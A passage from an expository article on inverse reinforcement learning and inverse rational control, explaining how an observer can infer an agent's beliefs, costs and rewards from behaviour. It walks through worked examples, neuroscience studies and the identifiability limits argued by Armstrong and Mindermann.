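because the box is still empty only if food has failed to arrive $n$ times in a row. The food is worth 1 and opening the box costs $c$, in effort or lost time. To keep things simple, suppose the animal opens the box as soon as $b_n$ reaches $c$.

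An animal that believes $\lambda = 0.1$ waits 7 steps and opens the box. By then it thinks food is present with probability $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 0.52. One step earlier the probability was 0.47, and the animal didn't open the box, so the cost must lie between 0.47 and 0.52.

An observer who assumes $\lambda = 0.2$ calculates a belief of 0.74 after six steps and 0.79 after seven, and concludes that the cost lies between those two figures, which is about 50% higher than the true cost. Even if food really does arrive in the box with probability 0.2, the observer is wrong to assume that the animal knows this. Watching the animal wait seven steps another hundred times won't reveal the error, since both explanations predict the same wait.

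Suppose that a red light on the box flashes at step 3, and the animal knows that a flash is three times as likely when food is present. The animal that believes $\lambda = 0.1$ was 27 per cent sure of food before the flash. The flash triples the odds, which raises its confidence to 53 per cent, so it opens the box. An animal that believed $\lambda = 0.2$ would go from 49 to 74 per cent. If its cost were between 0.74 and 0.79, it would keep waiting unless the cost was at the very bottom of that range. The response to the flash can therefore distinguish between two explanations that the waiting times could not.

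This works only if the observer also sees the flash. An observer who has the right $\lambda$ but misses the flash sees the animal open the box after three steps and estimates the cost at between 0.19 and 0.27, about half its true value.

The threshold rule leaves out planning. An animal that plans ahead might wait past the break-even point for opening the box, because food will be more likely a step later. It might also have another box to try. A full method has to work out the best time to open the box for each set of beliefs and costs.

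### Inverse rational control

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, proposed such a method for neuroscience experiments. They assume that an animal understands the structure of its task but may be wrong about the parameter values, and that it acts optimally given its beliefs. They call this behaviour rational, even when it is far from optimal in the real task. The method estimates the animal's beliefs and rewards together.

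The test case has two boxes some distance apart. Food appears and disappears in each box at random. Each box displays a colour that is an unreliable hint of whether it holds food, with redder colours more common when food is present and bluer ones when it is absent. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or do nothing.

The observer first writes the task as a POMDP with unknown parameters $\theta$. For the two boxes, these are the rates at which the animal thinks food appears and disappears, how informative it thinks the colours are, and how much pressing and travelling reduce its reward. $\theta$ need not match the experimenter's settings, which determine what actually happens in the boxes.

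For any trial value of $\theta$, the observer can work out how the animal would revise its beliefs by applying the usual POMDP update with the animal's assumed probabilities, $O_\theta$ and $p_\theta$, in place of the real ones. When the animal opens a box, its belief that the box contains food drops to zero, because either the box was empty or the animal has just eaten the food. The belief then starts to rise again.

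The next job is to find the best policy for an animal with those assumptions. The belief state summarises everything the animal has learned that bears on its decision, so the observer can treat it as the state in an ordinary MDP. The value of an action is then

$$Q_\theta(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P_\theta(o \mid b,a)\,V_\theta(b')$$

The animal doesn't know what it will see next, so it values each action by averaging over the possible observations, each of which would lead to a different belief state $b'$. An action that reveals where the food is can therefore be worth taking because it improves later choices, even if the animal doesn't enjoy it. The softmax rule turns these values into action probabilities, as before.

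Belief is continuous, so an exact solution would have to cover infinitely many belief states. Wu and colleagues divide the belief about each box into a limited number of levels. They argue that this is realistic as well as convenient, because an animal would have trouble telling 70 per cent confidence from 80 per cent.

### Estimating beliefs and parameters in turn

The observer has a record of the colours, the food the animal found and its actions. If the animal updated its beliefs exactly, this record would determine its belief state for any given $\theta$. But Wu and colleagues also let the belief drift at random to neighbouring levels, so the observer can only assign a probability to each level. They treat the belief states as hidden variables and use expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between two calculations.

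In the expectation step, the observer holds $\theta$ fixed and estimates the beliefs from both the evidence and the actions. Suppose that, after seeing the colours, the observer thinks it equally likely that the animal gives food a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. The food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Ignoring the future, pressing is worth −0.1 if the belief is 0.4 and 0.1 if it is 0.6, so the animal presses with probability 0.27 or 0.73. If it presses, the observer becomes 73 per cent sure that its belief was 0.6. The algorithm estimates the belief at every moment in this way, using the whole record.

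In the maximisation step, the observer holds these estimates fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\Big\langle \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid b_t) \;+\; \sum_t \log P_\theta(b_{t+1} \mid b_t,a_t,o_{t+1}) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the possible belief histories, weighted by the probabilities from the expectation step. The first sum is high when the actions are likely given the beliefs, and the second is high when the beliefs are likely given the evidence. Costs and rewards affect only the first sum, while the animal's assumptions about the food and the colours affect both.

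The observer then re-estimates the beliefs with the new $\theta$ and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. No round makes the fit worse, but the process can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. It produces an estimate of $\theta$ and, for each moment, a probability distribution over the animal's beliefs, which are themselves probabilities.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager. Food appeared in the two boxes with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 per step, but the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.15. It also assumed that food disappeared about twice as fast as it actually did, and that the colours were slightly more informative than they were. Food gave a reward of 1, while pressing the button reduced the reward by 0.3 and each step of travel reduced it by 0.2.

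From 5,000 time steps, the algorithm recovered beliefs that correlated strongly with the forager's true ones. Its estimates of the forager's assumptions were less accurate. The estimated forager expected food to appear faster and last longer than the true one did, and it had a higher cost of pressing the button. These errors offset each other, as in the single-box example, because the higher cost stopped the estimated forager from pressing more often despite its greater optimism about food.

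Wu and colleagues then simulated an agent with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. They took this as a sign that the method works, and expected more data to reduce the remaining errors. The match is good evidence that the estimates can predict behaviour in the same task, but it also means that 5,000 steps did little to distinguish foragers with different beliefs and costs.

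### One policy for a whole family of agents

Dividing beliefs into levels quickly becomes impractical. With ten levels per box, two boxes have 100 combinations and six have a million. The algorithm also has to solve the decision problem again every time it changes $\theta$. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, replaced the levels with continuous quantities and solved the problem once, in advance, for all values of $\theta$. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) published a fuller version under the same title.

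Both groups simulated an existing laboratory task known as catching fireflies. A target blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual world and then disappears, and the agent has to travel to it and stop close enough to earn a reward. The world has no landmarks, and the agent can judge its speed only from the ground texture flowing past. It therefore has to keep a running estimate of its position relative to the target, and of how uncertain that estimate is.

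Kwon and colleagues represent this belief as a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. An extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking moving objects, updates both after each observation. The agent might be wrong about how strongly the controls act or how noisy its senses are, so $\theta$ includes its assumptions about these as well as its rewards.

To find good policies, the researchers train two neural networks by reinforcement learning. The "actor" network takes a belief and a value of $\theta$, and outputs an action. The "critic" network takes the same inputs plus an action, and estimates the action's long-run value. Each training episode uses a new, randomly chosen $\theta$. After training, the actor can supply a nearly optimal policy for any agent in the family, such as one that overestimates how reliable its vision is or one that dislikes effort.

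The observer then searches for the member of the family that behaves most like the real agent. The networks are smooth functions of $\theta$, so the observer can calculate which small change to $\theta$ would make the recorded actions more probable, make that change, and repeat.

The observer in this version sees less than in the two-box task. The record contains the agent's true positions and its actions, but not what its noisy senses told it. Daptardar and colleagues filled the gap with the single most likely observation at each moment. Kwon and colleagues draw many possible histories of observations, 50 in their experiments, and work out the beliefs each would have produced. They then choose $\theta$ to maximise

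$$\sum_{l}\sum_t \Big[\log O_\theta\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t\big) + \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}\big)\Big]$$

where $l$ labels the sampled histories. A good $\theta$ makes the imagined observations plausible given where the agent really was, and makes the actions sensible given the resulting beliefs. Sampling matters because an agent with poor senses will sometimes be badly wrong about its position, and a single best guess about what it saw would hide this.

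In simulations with 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the agents' true parameters. Daptardar and colleagues also compared the inferred beliefs with the agents' true beliefs along individual paths. The believed position of the firefly and the uncertainty about it both matched well.

These results depend on restricting $\theta$ to a short list of meaningful quantities. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that rewards and dynamics are generally not identifiable when inferred together, and that their approach needs a sufficiently constrained model. They also note that a good fit to a real animal's behaviour would not prove that the animal belongs to the assumed family of models.

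### What the observer takes as known

An older approach avoids some of this uncertainty by estimating only the reward. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended Ng and Russell's algorithm to POMDPs. They assume that both the observer and the agent know the dynamics, how reliable the agent's observations are and what the agent believed at the start. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to recompute each belief state from a record of what the agent saw and did.

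Even when the expert's beliefs are known, the calculation is hard. A small MDP has a finite number of policies to compare with the expert's, but a POMDP has infinitely many, because a policy must specify an action for every possible belief. Choi and Kim compare the expert's policy with a limited set of alternatives, and only at beliefs that the expert reaches. In one navigation problem with 20 states, their simplest method would have needed more than four quadrillion alternatives. A better method, based on a theorem from POMDP planning, needed 3,260 and took about six seconds.

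One of their test problems shows why it matters to know the agent's beliefs. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize worth 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose the agent thinks its hearing is only 70 per cent reliable, unlike in Choi and Kim's model, and, for simplicity, that it opens a door as soon as the expected reward is above zero. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, it is 84 per cent sure the tiger is there, which is not enough. After the third time it is 93 per cent sure and opens the right-hand door. An observer who assumes 85 per cent reliability thinks the agent was already 97 per cent sure after the second time. To explain the delay, the observer has to conclude that the penalty for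 meeting the tiger is more than 320.

An observer can also learn about the environment from an expert's behaviour, if the expert understands it. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* describes algorithms that improve estimates of a POMDP's parameters in this way. They assume that the expert knows the true model, so anything the expert appears to believe counts as evidence about the world. If the expert might be mistaken, the same calculation would estimate only what the expert believes.

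### Poor eyesight or a liking for the light

An agent that can't see well may behave as though it has unusual tastes. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for distinguishing poor perception from unusual tastes. "Inverse optimal control" is the engineers' name for much the same problem as IRL, usually with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.

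Their observer sees only the agent's movements. The agent's observations, its beliefs and the commands it sends to its muscles are all hidden. This makes the likelihood difficult to compute, because the next movement depends on the agent's belief, which depends on everything it has seen so far. Straub and colleagues solve this by keeping a running estimate of the belief. If $s_t$ is the recorded state and $b_t$ the agent's belief, the probability of the next state is

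$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t}) = \int p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, b_t)\,p(b_t \mid s_{1:t})\,db_t$$

The observer considers each possible belief, predicts where an agent with that belief would go next, and weights the prediction by how probable the belief is. After the agent moves, the observer assigns more probability to the beliefs under which that movement was likely. To speed this up, the method approximates the problem as linear near the recorded path and treats every distribution as Gaussian.

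In the clearest test, an agent crosses a room to a target, and it senses its own position less accurately the farther it is from a lamp. In Straub and colleagues' setting, the typical error is 0.2 at a distance of 1 from the lamp and 2 at a distance of 10. The best plan is to go to the lamp first, even if that means moving away from the target, get a clear idea of its position, and then head for the target. An observer might easily conclude that the agent likes being in the light.

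Straub and colleagues included a liking for the light as a parameter and set its true value to zero. From 100 simulated paths, their method correctly estimated a value close to zero and about the right amount of perceptual uncertainty. They compared it with a method based on maximum causal entropy, which doesn't model what the agent can and can't see. That method also found the target, but it attributed the detour to a desire to be in the lit part of the room.

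They ran four other tests, including simulated arm reaching and navigation, each with 100 sets of parameters. The unknowns were the penalties for effort and for still moving at the end, and the noise in the agent's senses and muscles. For reaching, the median error in the estimates was 11 per cent, against 93 per cent for the comparison method. For navigation, the errors were 31 and 199 per cent. These tests suit the new method, since the simulated agents plan and update their beliefs in the way that it assumes. Straub and colleagues expect the method to do badly when a belief has several peaks, for example when an agent thinks its keys are either in the kitchen or in the car. They also warn that with more unknowns, several answers may fit equally well.

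The methods differ in what the observer sees and what the model leaves open:

| Method | The observer sees | The observer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | Actions and the agent's observations, or its whole policy | Rewards |
| Wu and colleagues | Actions and the agent's observations | Rewards, costs and the agent's assumptions about the task |
| Kwon and colleagues | Actions and true states | Rewards, costs and the agent's assumptions about the task |
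| Straub and colleagues | True states | Costs, and noise in the agent's senses and movements |

All four methods have the agent update its beliefs by Bayes' rule or a close approximation to it, but real agents may keep less information than this would give them. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent that is penalised for each bit of information its beliefs contain about the world, as well as for effort and for missing its target. Such an agent may sensibly keep only a rough idea of where things are. An observer who leaves out the penalty on information could wrongly conclude that the agent sees poorly.

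Learning also complicates the inference, because the agent's assumptions change while its behaviour is being recorded. In an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, a researcher who uses inverse rational control said that the observer would need a model of why it is rational to learn in that way. The reason might depend on the limits of the animal's brain, since a connection between two neurons can typically respond only to local information.

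### The food-truck experiment

In 2017, Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented a model, known as a Bayesian theory of mind, in which people treat one another as POMDP planners. The observer in the model infers what a person wants, believes and has seen from that person's actions.

In the main experiment, volunteers watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, sometimes came to the campus. The student could see one spot from the start, but a building hid the other. After each animation, the volunteers rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what the student had initially expected to find in the hidden spot.

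In one case, the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. This suggests that the student hoped for something better than Korean food and didn't think Lebanese food was better. The student therefore probably likes Mexican food best, and must have thought that a Mexican truck might be behind the building, although there is none on the campus. If we considered only where the student ended up, we would infer that Korean food was the student's favourite.

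The model's estimates closely matched the volunteers' average ratings, more closely for desires than for beliefs. A simplified version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were did worse, especially on beliefs. In a second experiment, the volunteers knew which food the student preferred but could not see where it was, and judged its location from the student's movements.

These comparisons are with the volunteers' judgements. The student was an animation, so it had no true belief for the model or the volunteers to infer. The experiment is evidence about how people attribute beliefs to others, but it can't show how often those attributions are correct.

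The setting is also simpler than foraging because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the hidden facts in this earlier work stay the same until the agent sees them. A truck behind the building doesn't drive off while the student is walking, so the student stays uncertain until one look settles it. The volunteers had to judge what the student expected before that look. In the two-box task, the animal's confidence changes with every step, and the observer has to follow it throughout.

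### Monkeys, people and recordings of their brains

Inverse rational control was first applied to experimental data from monkeys catching virtual fireflies with a joystick. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, a conference abstract by Chen and a co-author (2022), reports that the fitted model captured the animals' behaviour. According to the model, the monkeys changed how much they relied on what they saw when the joystick controls responded unexpectedly, and they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The monkeys' true parameters are unknown, and the abstract proposes looking for the inferred beliefs in the brain.

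*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to look for an animal's beliefs in its neural activity. The observer first infers the animal's changing beliefs from its behaviour alone, then looks for patterns of neural activity that match them and checks whether those patterns change over time as the beliefs should under the model. If they do, Xaq Pitkow said in a summary published by Baylor College of Medicine, researchers can be more confident that they have captured the brain's own computation. The method was demonstrated on an artificial brain. Pitkow said in a talk that the team trained a neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and recovered the properties of the network that produced them.

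Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) gave two monkeys a similar task in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*. The monkeys moved freely between two boxes 120 centimetres apart. As in the single-box example, food arrived in each box at a constant average rate and stayed until the monkey pressed a button. The average wait was 10, 15, 25 or 30 seconds, and changed without warning. No cue showed whether a box held food. A wireless device recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, during 30 sessions that included 8,862 presses.

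The monkeys behaved as though they knew that waiting improved their chances of getting food. After a press that produced no food, they waited longer before trying the same box again than they did after a successful press. The difference was 10 per cent if they had waited 3 to 5 seconds before the failed press, and 42 per cent if they had waited more than 8. They were also more likely to switch to the other box when a press failed after a long wait. An animal that expected food more strongly after a long wait would be more surprised to get none. The effects were modest, though, and the waiting times after successful and failed presses overlapped heavily.

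Shahidi and colleagues also showed that a common summary of foraging is weak evidence about beliefs. Animals often divide their effort between food sources roughly in proportion to what each has recently supplied, a pattern known as matching. The researchers simulated one agent that left a box after a certain number of failures, with no notion of time or probability, and another that knew the exact probability of food in both boxes. Both agents produced nearly the same matching.

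The recordings added information that the behaviour lacked. Shahidi and colleagues looked for patterns of neural activity that tracked two quantities the monkey could use to predict food: the time since its last press, and how often the current box had been producing food compared with the other. The actual quantities were better at predicting whether the next press would produce food, but the neural patterns before the press, when the monkey didn't yet know the result, were better at predicting what it would do afterwards, including whether it would change boxes and how long it would wait.

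This would be expected if the neural patterns reflect the monkey's own estimates, including its errors, since a monkey that misjudges how long it has been waiting will act on the misjudged time. Shahidi and colleagues found no difference in head, arm or eye movements between presses that led to a switch and presses that didn't, which makes it less likely that they had merely detected preparations for the next move. But activity that predicts a choice could also reflect how hungry or tired the monkey is. The study did not fit a POMDP, so it does not estimate the rate at which each monkey thought food arrived or the penalty each monkey attached to a press.

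Recordings can also help to rule out a specific rival explanation, as they did in a study of people, *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*. Participants tracked a hidden state that occasionally reversed. In one condition they only observed the evidence, and in the other the evidence was the outcome of their own choices. They changed their minds more slowly when the evidence came from their choices, and in the fitted model this was because they believed reversals were rarer.

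The participants might instead have been discounting evidence that contradicted their choices, as people with a confirmation bias do. But the researchers could estimate the strength of each piece of contrary evidence from magnetic recordings of the participants' brain activity, and their estimates were equally precise in both conditions. The participants' choices were also equally sensitive to the evidence in both conditions. Both results count against the idea that the participants' brains were filtering out contrary evidence.

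## Why different goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour

A woman who takes an umbrella to work may expect rain, or may mind getting wet more than most people do. Let $p$ be the chance of rain as she sees it, $b$ the benefit of staying dry if it rains, and $c$ the cost of carrying the umbrella. Taking it is then worth $pb - c$ more than leaving it at home. If she is Boltzmann-rational and $\sigma = 1$, this difference is also the log-odds of her taking it:

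$$\log\frac{P(\text{take})}{P(\text{leave})} = pb - c$$

Suppose the observer knows that $c$ is 2. If the agent thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 and values staying dry at 10, the log-odds are 3 − 2 = 1, and she takes the umbrella on 73 per cent of such mornings. If she thinks the chance is 0.6 and values staying dry at 5, the log-odds are again 1. From a thousand such mornings, the observer could infer that $pb$ is about 3. That rules out some combinations, such as a chance of 0.3 with a benefit of 5, and any benefit below 3, because a probability can't exceed 1. But the observer still can't determine $p$ alone, since every value of $p$ above zero fits if $b$ is $3/p$.

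Suppose she then hears and believes a forecast of a 0.9 chance of rain. If staying dry is worth 10 to her, the log-odds of her taking the umbrella rise to 7, and she almost never leaves it behind. If staying dry is worth 5, the log-odds rise only to 2.5, and she still leaves it behind about one morning in thirteen.

This test depends on her accepting the forecast. Suppose staying dry is worth 10 to her but she distrusts forecasters, so her estimate rises only from 0.3 to 0.45. The log-odds are then 2.5, the same as for someone who values staying dry at 5 and fully believes the forecast. The observer therefore has to know how far the forecast changed her estimate, which is another fact about her beliefs.

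### Betting on the rain

The observer can find out how likely she thinks rain is by offering her a choice between two tickets. One pays $10 if it rains, and the other pays $10 if a spinner lands on red. The observer varies the size of the red segment until she doesn't care which ticket she gets, and takes the chance of red at that point as her probability of rain.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage formalised this idea by showing that if a person's choices obey certain rules of consistency, they match those of someone who maximises expected utility, with a single probability for each event. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave another version in 1963. In both versions, the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs.

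Suppose the woman thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, but $10 has a value to her of 20 in the rain, when she might want a taxi, and 10 otherwise. The rain ticket is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to her. A spinner ticket with chance $q$ of winning is worth $q$ × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10), or $13q$. She is indifferent between the two tickets when $q$ is 6/13, so the observer concludes that she thinks the chance of rain is about 0.46.

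The same substitution works for any belief. If $\mu(s)$ is her probability for state $s$, and $u_s$ is her utility for prizes in that state, an act $f$ that yields $f(s)$ has expected utility

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s)) = \sum_s \tilde\mu(s)\left[\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s(f(s))\right]$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ can be any other belief that gives every state some probability, and the bracketed term is a new utility function that exactly offsets the change in belief. Drèze (2018) writes in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that only the products of probabilities and utility scales matter to decisions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) adds that the problem remains even when some utility function that ignores the state fits all the choices, because that function may not be the person's own.

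Savage's rules do require that the woman's ranking of prizes not depend on the weather. If she prefers $10 to $5 when it is dry, she must also prefer it when it rains. She does, although money matters more to her in the rain. Her choices can't show whether the scale of her utility changes with the weather, so *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes the assumption of a constant scale as arbitrary and untestable.

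Later theorists dropped the assumption and looked for another way to identify a single probability. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, allow utility to depend on events, accept that many probabilities then fit, and offer economic reasons for choosing one of them. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of this kind. One doesn't guarantee a unique probability because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The other does, but the result may differ from the Anscombe–Aumann probability even for someone whose preferences pass the constancy test. Two reasonable definitions can therefore assign different beliefs to the same person.

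According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), an observer who only wants to predict which insurance a wife will buy can safely assume that her utility function is the same in every state, because every version of the theory makes the same predictions. An observer who wants to know what she believes can assume this only if she has no stake in which state comes about, and people usually buy insurance because they do have a stake.

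Constant utility is even harder to justify in inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer who assumed that the agent valued every state equally would have nothing left to infer.

### Counting the unknowns

When actions have consequences later on, there are many more beliefs to infer. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that a policy supplies. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the policy contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. By their count, the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics together contain

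$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

With 10 states and two actions, that makes 211 unknowns and 10 facts. The count is rough, since it treats one reward in each state as known and ignores the rule that transition probabilities add up to 1. Counting all the rewards but only the free probabilities gives 201 unknowns. More data of the same kind can't help, because the 10 facts already describe the whole policy.

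Even an observer who knew the agent's beliefs and discount factor would still have 20 rewards to find from 10 facts. That should leave one free number for each state, and it does. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state, and change the reward function to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This change, called potential shaping, gives the agent extra reward for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Suppose $h$ is 5 at a railway station and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Any action that the agent is sure will lead to the station gets an extra reward of 4.5, and whatever action it takes next, at the station, gets a penalty of 5. Discounted back one step, that penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the extra reward. The new reward function describes an agent that likes going to the station but dislikes being there, yet the agent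 behaves exactly as before.

In the soft Bellman equation, shaping lowers $Q$ by the same amount, $h(s)$, for every action in state $s$, so the softmax policy doesn't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) also states the converse, that for given dynamics, any two reward functions that produce the same softmax policy differ only by shaping.

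One reward function in the family is the logarithm of the policy. In the umbrella example, the reward is log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for taking the umbrella and log 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for leaving it. An agent with this reward function gets the most reward for the actions it takes most often. It has no reason to look ahead, because every state has a value of zero, which is the logarithm of the sum of its action probabilities (log 1).

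If the reward function makes every state worth zero, the agent doesn't care where its actions lead, so its beliefs about the dynamics can't affect what it does. We can therefore combine this reward function with any internal dynamics and get the observed policy. Unless the observer restricts the reward function, even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't rule out any belief the agent might have about what its actions do.

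Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that explain the same behaviour can lead to different predictions when the world changes. Suppose the bus company in Madison had moved its buses to longer routes, so they covered more miles each month. If Harold Zurcher was minimising costs and knew about the move, he might have started replacing engines at a different mileage. The log-policy reward function implies that his replacement policy would have stayed the same.

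Some questions do have the same answer for the whole family. Potential shaping changes the total expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to measure how much worse off an agent would be under another policy, without choosing a reward function first. In the umbrella example, always taking the umbrella scores −0.31 under the log-policy reward and never taking it scores −1.31. The difference of 1 is correct whether she thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 or 0.6.

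A reward can also depend on what happens after the action, as when an umbrella is useful only if it rains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows for this and finds structure in the ambiguity that earlier analyses had missed. The agent's choices depend only on the average reward it expects from each action, $\sum_{s'}\hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$. In the umbrella example, the average for taking the umbrella is $pb - c$, where $p$ and $b$ appear only as a product.

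### Planners and rewards

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its goals and beliefs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that assumption. People have biases, forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs, and no one has a complete list of these failings. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of them into a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person is then a pair: a planner $f$ and a reward function $R$ with

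$$f(R) = \pi$$

They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, so more watching would reveal nothing new. They also assume the person always does the same thing in the same state, so there is no random noise. The observer only has to split the policy into its two parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. So we can't infer anything about what a person wants from their policy alone. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that a machine can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

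The forecast experiment can't solve this problem, because the person's reaction to forecasts is already part of the policy. Suppose the log-odds of taking the umbrella rise to 7 after a forecast of a 0.9 chance of rain. Under the formula above, she couldn't value staying dry at 5, because she would have to think the chance of rain was 1.8. But if her planner can take any form, she may value staying dry at 5 and panic when she hears a forecast.

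When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simplicity isn't enough here, because at least three absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. The table applies them to someone who carries an umbrella whenever it is cloudy.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
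|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and carries an umbrella on cloudy days anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to act in exactly this way, and always succeeds |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything but this, and always fails |

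Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a million bits. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it can't be much longer either.

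A similar argument applies to a pair that we would consider sensible. If we negate the reward function and have the planner negate it again, the two changes cancel. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is almost as simple, but its goals are the opposite. Under this pair, the person with the umbrella wants to get soaked but always chooses the worst way to do it.

### How strong is the argument?

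Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They also sketch a proof that their result holds for measures of simplicity that count running time, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the planner or of the reward function doesn't help, since each absurd pair has at least one trivial part.

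The weaker step is the claim that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. The theorem shows only that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity, and the sensible pair could be too, or could even be the simplest. If people's brains work out how to reach goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain those goals and that way of planning. Each absurd pair would then be the same program with some extra code. The extra code might be short, but under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable.

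Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim a conjecture and their case for it mostly qualitative. They argue that human irrationality is complicated, and that philosophers have looked for a simple theory of it for thousands of years without success. But the question is whether the sensible pair is more complicated than human behaviour, and neither point settles that, because the behaviour is complicated too.

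Their better argument is that a sensible pair has to separate people's mistakes from their tastes, which a description of behaviour doesn't have to do. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program that predicts the prices has to include this effect. A sensible pair must also specify how much of each price is a mistake, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs don't need this detail because they imply that people never make mistakes or always do.

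People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. If these judgements don't follow from the behaviour, a sensible pair needs extra code to specify them. No one has shown how much, so a designer who relies on simplicity alone can't be sure of getting a sensible pair rather than an absurd one.

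A critic discussing *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay on how we attribute preferences to people, compares reward functions to thermometer scales. A scale can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, and the temperature is the same either way. Similarly, "maximises comfort" and "minimises the negative of comfort" might be two descriptions of one preference. This is a fair point about the reversed pair, but a machine that extracted the negative reward function and maximised it would still do harm. To prevent that, its designers would have to tell it that people generally try to increase their reward, which is an assumption about the planner. That assumption wouldn't rule out the indifferent or greedy pairs.

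### Adding assumptions or looking inside

A more general reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that modest assumptions should be enough. In a discussion called *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, one participant suggests assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. Another answers that this would lead to the wrong values, since the simplest possible values are none at all. Assuming competence has a similar weakness, because no planner is more competent than the greedy one, which gets the highest possible reward at every step.

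More specific assumptions can work. The restrictions built into inverse rational control, for example, exclude the absurd pairs before any data are collected. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. But they claim that no amount of observed behaviour can supply or confirm these assumptions.

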